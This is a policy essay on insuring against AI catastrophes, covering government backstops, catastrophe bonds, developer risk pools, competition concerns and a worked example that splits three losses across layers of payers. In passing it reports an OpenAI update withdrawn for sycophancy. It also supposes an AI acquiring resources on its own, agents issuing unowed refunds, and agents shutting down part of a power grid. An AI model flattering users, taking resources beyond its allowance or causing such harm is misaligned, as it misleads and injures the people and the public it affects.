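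The law would define which model failures qualified, how large total losses had to be, and who decided. CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers as a warning about vague terms. The insurers refused to cover losses from a 2017 cyberattack because their policies excluded acts of war, and the $1.4 billion dispute lasted until January 2024.

The nonprofit Fathom paid for the CSIS report, which recommends both the backstop and licensed private auditors for AI. Fathom promotes such auditors, so it has an interest in that recommendation, though this does not make the advice wrong.

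CSIS argues that if private insurance grows as optimists expect, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a guarantee has a cost even in years when it pays nothing. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that the government must pay $50 billion, the average cost is $50 million a year. Developers would get that protection free unless the government charged them for it.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, which stopped major building projects and grounded airlines whose loans or leases required the cover. In 2002, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Since 2020, an insurer's deductible has been 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year, and in a large enough attack the government pays 80% of the loss above that. An insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and a $700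 million loss would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

The government charges insurers nothing for this in advance. It can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on business policyholders, but the rate does not depend on how well a company protected its buildings. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

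Britain's terrorism pool, Pool Re, is a better model in one respect, because it has charged insurers premiums since 1993 and pays the government for the guarantee behind it. An AI backstop could do the same, though the premium would encourage developers to be careful only if it reflected each one's risk.

Setting that premium would require estimates of disasters that have not happened. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the federal government make insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such exercises probably estimate a disaster's cost better than its likelihood. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could help insurers estimate likelihood by giving them summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

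### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an article in the magazine AI Frontiers, proposes raising the money from investors. They would buy a bond, and a separate legal entity would keep their money in safe assets while the developer paid them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happened, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the losses. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims would not depend on anyone's ability to pay later.

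One proposal compares three possible triggers for payment. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, is quick to confirm but may be a poor sign of real harm. An industry-wide loss total avoids disputes about whose model was responsible but gives each developer less reason to be careful. The triggers could also be combined, with a technical failure moving the money into escrow and a court ruling releasing it.

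The return developers pay investors would depend on an independent safety rating, to keep developers careful. Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year to disasters and would want a return of 10–14% because nobody knows the true risk. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could initially buy a total of $350–500 million of cover. They would pay five to seven times the expected loss for cover worth about 1% of the model's $40 billion accident, though Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years.

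With a $100 million bond, the safety rating would have little effect. The difference between a 10% and a 14% return is $4 million a year, whereas halving the accident risk costs $35 million in the model.

Reti and Weil think that if investors refused to buy the bonds, this might show that the danger was greater than developers assumed. It might equally show that investors could not judge it. Trout and colleagues, who include Weil, point out that developers know far more than investors do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling a bond. They add that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

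### Proposals from before 2025

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a fund to compensate for uninsured damage caused by robots. The Parliament suggested that companies paying into the fund could have their liability limited in return.

In 2020, Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi proposed guarantee schemes for AI, modelled on those in financial regulation. These would compensate people who have little chance of winning in court because nobody could have foreseen the harm, whereas Friedman's plan helps victims who win against a bankrupt developer. The industry would provide at least part of the money, but the Erdélyis left the contribution formula open.

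In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the US government insure developers directly and charge them a fee for each large training run. Officials would estimate the cost of each type of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood.

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout proposed using a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It pays people more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict that 20% of them will call a risk high and 40% do, those who answered "high" earn a bonus. In theory, honest answers earn the most as long as most of the others are honest. The government could also ignore a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee.

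Basing the fee on computing power would be a serious weakness. Two developers that used the same computing power could pay the same fee even if one tested its model much more thoroughly. Trout himself criticizes the government's old charges for insuring nuclear plants for a similar reason, because they depended on power output and gave owners no reason to take care in other ways.

His plan for spending the fees is more promising. Developers would choose safety research projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions. Under the formula he recommends, a project receives

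(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If five developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. This rewards research that many companies find useful and reduces free-riding, but the government would have to stop companies from trading support for each other's projects.

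### Official plans in 2026

In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialized insurance and called for a shared national risk reserve to support it, according to CSIS. Three regions will test the system. The aim is to help companies adopt new technology faster, so the reserve could lower premiums without making anyone more careful.

American lawmakers have paid more attention to auditing than to shared compensation funds. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, according to AI Frontiers. An earlier draft required an audit every six months. Such audits could help a shared fund set each developer's contribution according to its risk.

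An Ohio bill, however, could weaken a pool like Friedman's. If a licensed auditor had verified an AI system against a certain kind of harm, courts would presume that the company was not liable for that harm. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as hiding a known risk. Fewer victims would win, so the pool would pay out less often and rivals would have less reason to monitor each other. CSIS reports that the bill was still in committee in early August.

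### Lessons from cyber insurance

The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff base their doubts about AI insurance on insurers' record with cyberattacks. CSIS is much more optimistic about insurance but accepts that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

A developers' mutual would avoid some of the cyber insurers' problems. It would not have to underprice risks to win customers from competitors, and with only a few members it could inspect each one closely. But its members would set their own prices, and it would have even less loss history to draw on than the early cyber insurers did.

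Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that regulators should require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. These reports would help a pool even if Schwarcz and Wolff's wider doubts proved wrong. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Other sceptics think shared funds may be unnecessary. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated because a private market would develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but their argument is weaker for catastrophes because the new AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer.

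### Competition and closed clubs

The shipowners' clubs have had to defend their cooperation to competition authorities for decades. They received a formal exemption from European competition rules in 1985. When the exemption expired ten years later, the European Commission found some of their terms too restrictive, according to the law firm CMS. The clubs changed their agreement, and the Commission accepted the new version because no club could offer as much cover alone. Mondaq reports that the Commission also allowed rules limiting price competition between clubs, but only for ten years.

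The European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2012) announced that the Commission had closed a later investigation into whether the agreements reduced competition between clubs.

A temporary exemption with regular reviews would suit an AI pool too. Like the clubs, its members could argue that none of them could get enough cover alone. That argument would justify sharing claims, but not letting members decide when a rival could release a model.

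The largest members could also use a pool's rules to keep newcomers out. If every member had to contribute $100 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay 1% of it, while a startup with $100 million would pay all of its revenue. Requiring an expensive test could have the same effect. If the law required developers to join, refusing a company membership would amount to banning it. Members could also agree on standards so low that all of them passed.

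Afroze would have state regulators approve the contribution formula, review the safety standards and investigate members' complaints. That seems the minimum oversight for a pool with so few members. Contributions should depend on how much harm a company's systems could do, so that a startup with a weak model would pay little. Voting rights would be harder to settle. The biggest developers would owe the most after a catastrophe and could reasonably ask for the most votes, but those votes would give them control over the rules for their future competitors.

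## Three AI losses run through a full set of layers

A country could combine many of these ideas in one scheme, in which deployers pay first, then the developer and its insurers, then a pool of rival developers, and finally the state. The scheme below is an illustration, and every amount in it is a guess, chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic simple.

- Each deployer keeps the first $250,000 of a loss.
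- A large developer has a retention of $250 million, and its insurers pay the next $1 billion. The developer then pays from its remaining assets until $10 billion in all is gone, which is everything it and its insurers can pay.
- A pool of five large developers pays next. They have already paid in $2 billion, and each survivor can owe up to $3 billion more after a loss.
- The state may pay for whatever remains.

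The table shows who pays how much for each of three losses, in millions of dollars. The shared defect appears twice because the result depends on whether it legally counts as one loss or as thousands.

| Whose money | $40 million judgment | Shared defect, counted separately | Shared defect, counted as one | $40 billion catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deployers | 0 | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Developer | 8 | 0 | 800 | 9,000 |
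| Developer's insurers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14,000 |
| State or victims | 32 | 0 | 0 | 16,000 |

### A judgment against a bankrupt startup

Suppose a court orders a small developer to pay $40 million to someone its software injured. The developer has no insurance and goes bankrupt. Its estate, the money left for creditors, can pay the victim only $8 million. The pool covers only catastrophes, so the victim is $32 million short.

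The pool could start paying such claims, but its five members would then be responsible for hundreds of startups they cannot inspect. A separate insolvency fund for ordinary claims would work better. It could pay the victim $40 million immediately, take over the claim against the estate, and collect the $8 million when the bankruptcy ends.

A small levy on developers' revenue could probably pay for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a levy of 0.1% would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic, enough to cover two shortfalls of this size, though nobody knows how many there would be.

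The fund would not directly make the startup less careful, since the startup loses everything it owns either way. But the startup's business customers might stop checking whether it could pay for harm it caused them, much as depositors stopped watching insured banks. The fund could therefore pay injured members of the public in full and business customers only in part.

Compulsory insurance would keep many claims away from the fund. The largest dedicated AI policies, at $50 million, could have covered this judgment. But Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, so a strict requirement could shut out some startups. Large developers could require the startups that build on their models to carry insurance, and the levy would give them a reason to do so.

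### One defect at 20,000 deployers

Suppose a developer updates its model, and the update makes deployers' AI agents issue refunds that nobody is owed. Each of 20,000 deployers loses $100,000 before anyone notices. The total is $2 billion, but every loss is below the $250,000 retention, so the deployers pay for all of it.

A change to a model can reach every customer at once. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues note that most companies building applications on these models keep a backup model from another provider, which should limit the damage from an outage. A backup would help less with wrong refunds, because the deployer would have to notice the problem before switching.

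The deployers could not easily insure against this loss either. If 1% of them normally had a $100,000 claim each year, an insurer covering all 20,000 in full would expect to pay $20 million, but the faulty update would cost it $2 billion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* catalogs 55 AI threats and singles out this dependence on a few models as the clearest case of a new insurance problem.

A common-cause rule would correct the result. When one model defect causes losses at many deployers, the rule adds the losses together, leaves the deployers with 10%, and treats the rest as a single loss to the developer. Each deployer bears $10,000. The remaining $1.8 billion uses up the developer's $250 million retention and its $1 billion of insurance, and the developer pays the last $550 million from its other assets. The pool pays nothing, so careful rivals do not pay for the faulty update.

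The rule would have to override the liability caps in developers' contracts. Otherwise, if each deployer had paid $20,000 in fees over the past year and could claim no more than that, the developer would owe at most $400 million. Sellers reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, some of its contracts already include uncapped indemnities.

The developer's insurance policy would also have to treat the losses as a single loss. If the policy applied the $250 million retention to each deployer's claim separately, the insurers would pay nothing and the developer would have to pay the whole $1.8 billion itself.

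Insurers and policyholders have fought over such definitions before. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts usually ask whether losses happened close together in time and place, a test that helps little when the same model fails in 20,000 offices. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what makes losses related, for example whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

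Someone must also establish that the model caused the losses. A developer facing a $1.8 billion bill would have good reason to blame the deployers' own software. If the deployers had kept adequate logs, investigators could run the same prompts on the model without that software and see whether the error recurs. At $20,000 per investigation, checking every deployer would cost $400 million. Checking a random sample of 400 would cost $8 million and should be enough to show whether the defect was widespread.

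The 10% share is a compromise, because it gives deployers less reason to take precautions. Suppose a deployer has a 5% chance each year of losing $100,000 and could halve that chance with a check costing $1,000 a year. The check saves the deployer an average of $2,500 a year if it bears the full loss, but only $250 if it bears a tenth. The rule should therefore protect only deployers that followed the developer's written safety conditions. The others would keep the usual $250,000 retention.

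A common-cause loss could be much larger. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) considers a model failure with a 1% yearly chance and an average loss of $50,000 per customer. Its totals correspond to between 100,000 and 10 million customers. With 100,000 customers, the failure would cost $5 billion, and the developer and its insurers could pay their $4.5 billion share without the pool. With a million customers, it would cost $50 billion. Deployers would bear $5 billion, the developer and its insurers $10 billion and the pool $14 billion, leaving $21 billion unpaid.

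The paper recommends private insurance for ordinary harms and a pooled or public layer for shocks that hit many customers at once. That division seems right for the million-customer failure, but under this scheme a common-cause loss reaches the pool only above about $11 billion, so the developer's own layers can handle many smaller shocks.

### A $40 billion catastrophe

Finally, suppose a developer's agents shut down part of a power grid and cause $40 billion of harm. The developer was running the agents itself, so no deployer shares the loss. The developer and its insurers pay $10 billion. The pool pays $14 billion, using the $2 billion it already holds and $3 billion collected from each of the four surviving developers. The state or the victims bear the remaining $16 billion.

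If a second member has failed, the pool can collect from only three companies, so it pays $11 billion and leaves $19 billion. A second failure is quite plausible, because a catastrophe could scare investors away from the whole industry just when the pool's members need cash.

The pool might also pay slowly. American reactor owners can spread their maximum payment over more than six years. If AI developers had the same right, each surviving developer would pay about $470 million in the first year, and the pool would have only $3.9 billion of its $14 billion by then. The state would need to lend it the other $10 billion to pay victims promptly. The surviving developers would repay that loan, so it would cost taxpayers much less than the $16 billion layer above the pool.

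The state could also recover the $16 billion from the industry. Each of the four surviving developers would then owe $200 million a year for 20 years, without interest. If the state didn't recover the money, its promise would cost it an average of $80 million a year for each developer with $10 billion to lose, at the economic model's yearly risk of 0.5%.

### The evidence for each choice

Each main choice in the scheme has some evidence on both sides.

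| Choice | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large retention | Small Texas oil producers polluted less once they had to post bonds | Angelova's experiment found that people unable to pay full damages were no less careful |
| Exhaustion trigger | In the economic model, it leaves a developer as careful as it would be with no pool | Shareholder-owned insurers made riskier investments after funds with this trigger began |
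| Risk-based contributions | Fuel-tank leaks fell further in Michigan, where insurers charged for risk, than in Illinois | Cyber insurers never found a reliable way to verify customers' security, according to CSIS |
| Calls capped at $3 billion | Indiana's banks supervised each other well when each had a large but limited stake in the others | State bank funds with capped calls all stopped paying in the 1920s |
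| Later recovery by the state | Other Japanese nuclear operators helped pay for Fukushima | The US terrorism program also allows later recovery, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence of moral hazard |

Indiana's banks guaranteed all of each other's debts, so their experience is better evidence for a large stake than for a cap. A developer with $10 billion would lose 30% of it to a $3 billion call, which should be a large enough loss for it to take seriously.

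Discounts in other industries make risk-based contributions look more promising. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%. For a pool member that normally paid $100 million a year, those differences would be worth up to about $40 million and $25 million. In the economic model, a developer with $10 billion to lose needs an extra $32 million a year to make the best level of safety spending worthwhile. A discount as large as the nuclear one would therefore be enough, and one as large as the cyber one would cover most of that amount.

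The discount works only if the pool can tell which developers have earned it, and only while members are paying contributions. Five members contributing $100 million each a year would fill the $2 billion fund in four years, and if contributions then stopped, so would the discounts. The pool could instead keep collecting contributions and return some of the money to its safest members.

The cap on calls can also remove the reward for safety. In the $40 billion catastrophe, every surviving company pays the full $3 billion cap, so the safest owes as much as the riskiest. The cap could instead vary with risk. If the four survivors had risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, caps of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion, $2.4 billion and $1.2 billion would raise the same $12 billion.

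### Which guesses matter most

The $10 billion limit on what a developer can pay is far too low for some companies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Anthropic could pay for the whole $40 billion catastrophe. In mid-2025, Trout thought it would have to raise money to pay even $20 billion.

If the pool took over from Anthropic at a fixed $10 billion, instead of when Anthropic could pay no more, its rivals and perhaps taxpayers would pay $30 billion that Anthropic could afford. The economic model predicts that the fixed limit would also quadruple Anthropic's accident risk, from 0.125% to 0.5%, if the pool's charges didn't depend on how careful Anthropic was.

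A large cash balance may not last. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz, so much of its cash could be gone by the time a court ruled on a catastrophe. Suppliers with unpaid contracts could be competing with victims for the rest. A pool would need to check its members' finances regularly and could require each one to keep a minimum reserve.

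The assumed $1 billion of insurance is probably too optimistic. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million, and Anthropic has warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage," as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. With $300 million, the developer in the shared-defect case would pay $1.5 billion of its own money instead of $800 million. In the catastrophe, the shortfall would grow by just $700 million, to $16.7 billion.

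The insurance must also come from outside the company. Trout warns that the largest AI firms would insure themselves if the law let them use captives (their own insurance subsidiaries). If the $1 billion came from a captive the developer had funded from its existing assets, it would add nothing to what victims could collect. The developer could pay only $9 billion in the catastrophe, leaving $17 billion unpaid.

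If ordinary insurers will not sell enough cover and developers do not form the mutual that Trout favors, the alternative is a joint underwriting association, in which insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. Trout expects it to charge substantially higher premiums and probably to invest less in preventing losses.

Raising the cap on calls would do more for victims of the catastrophe than buying more insurance. The four surviving developers could cover the $16 billion shortfall if each owed up to $7 billion instead of $3 billion. Anthropic could easily pay that, but a developer with $10 billion would lose 70% of what it owned because of a rival's accident, and might fail as well.

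There is almost no evidence to support the deployers' $250,000 retention and 10% share. The right figures depend on how large deployers' losses usually are and how much those losses fall when a deployer takes more care. Insurers could learn both from claims data once they record which claims involve AI.

The size of the catastrophe is the hardest number to estimate. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb losses in the low tens of billions of dollars with some strain, but treat losses above $50 billion as largely uninsurable without the state. Friedman compares the possible damage from an AI attack on infrastructure to that of Hurricane Katrina, an estimated $125 billion. The private layers here would pay $24 billion of a loss that size, or 19%.

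Even that comparison leaves out most of the possible economic damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if companies stopped adopting AI and insurers withdrew their cover. Victims generally cannot sue over a slower economy, so these layers would not cover most of that loss.
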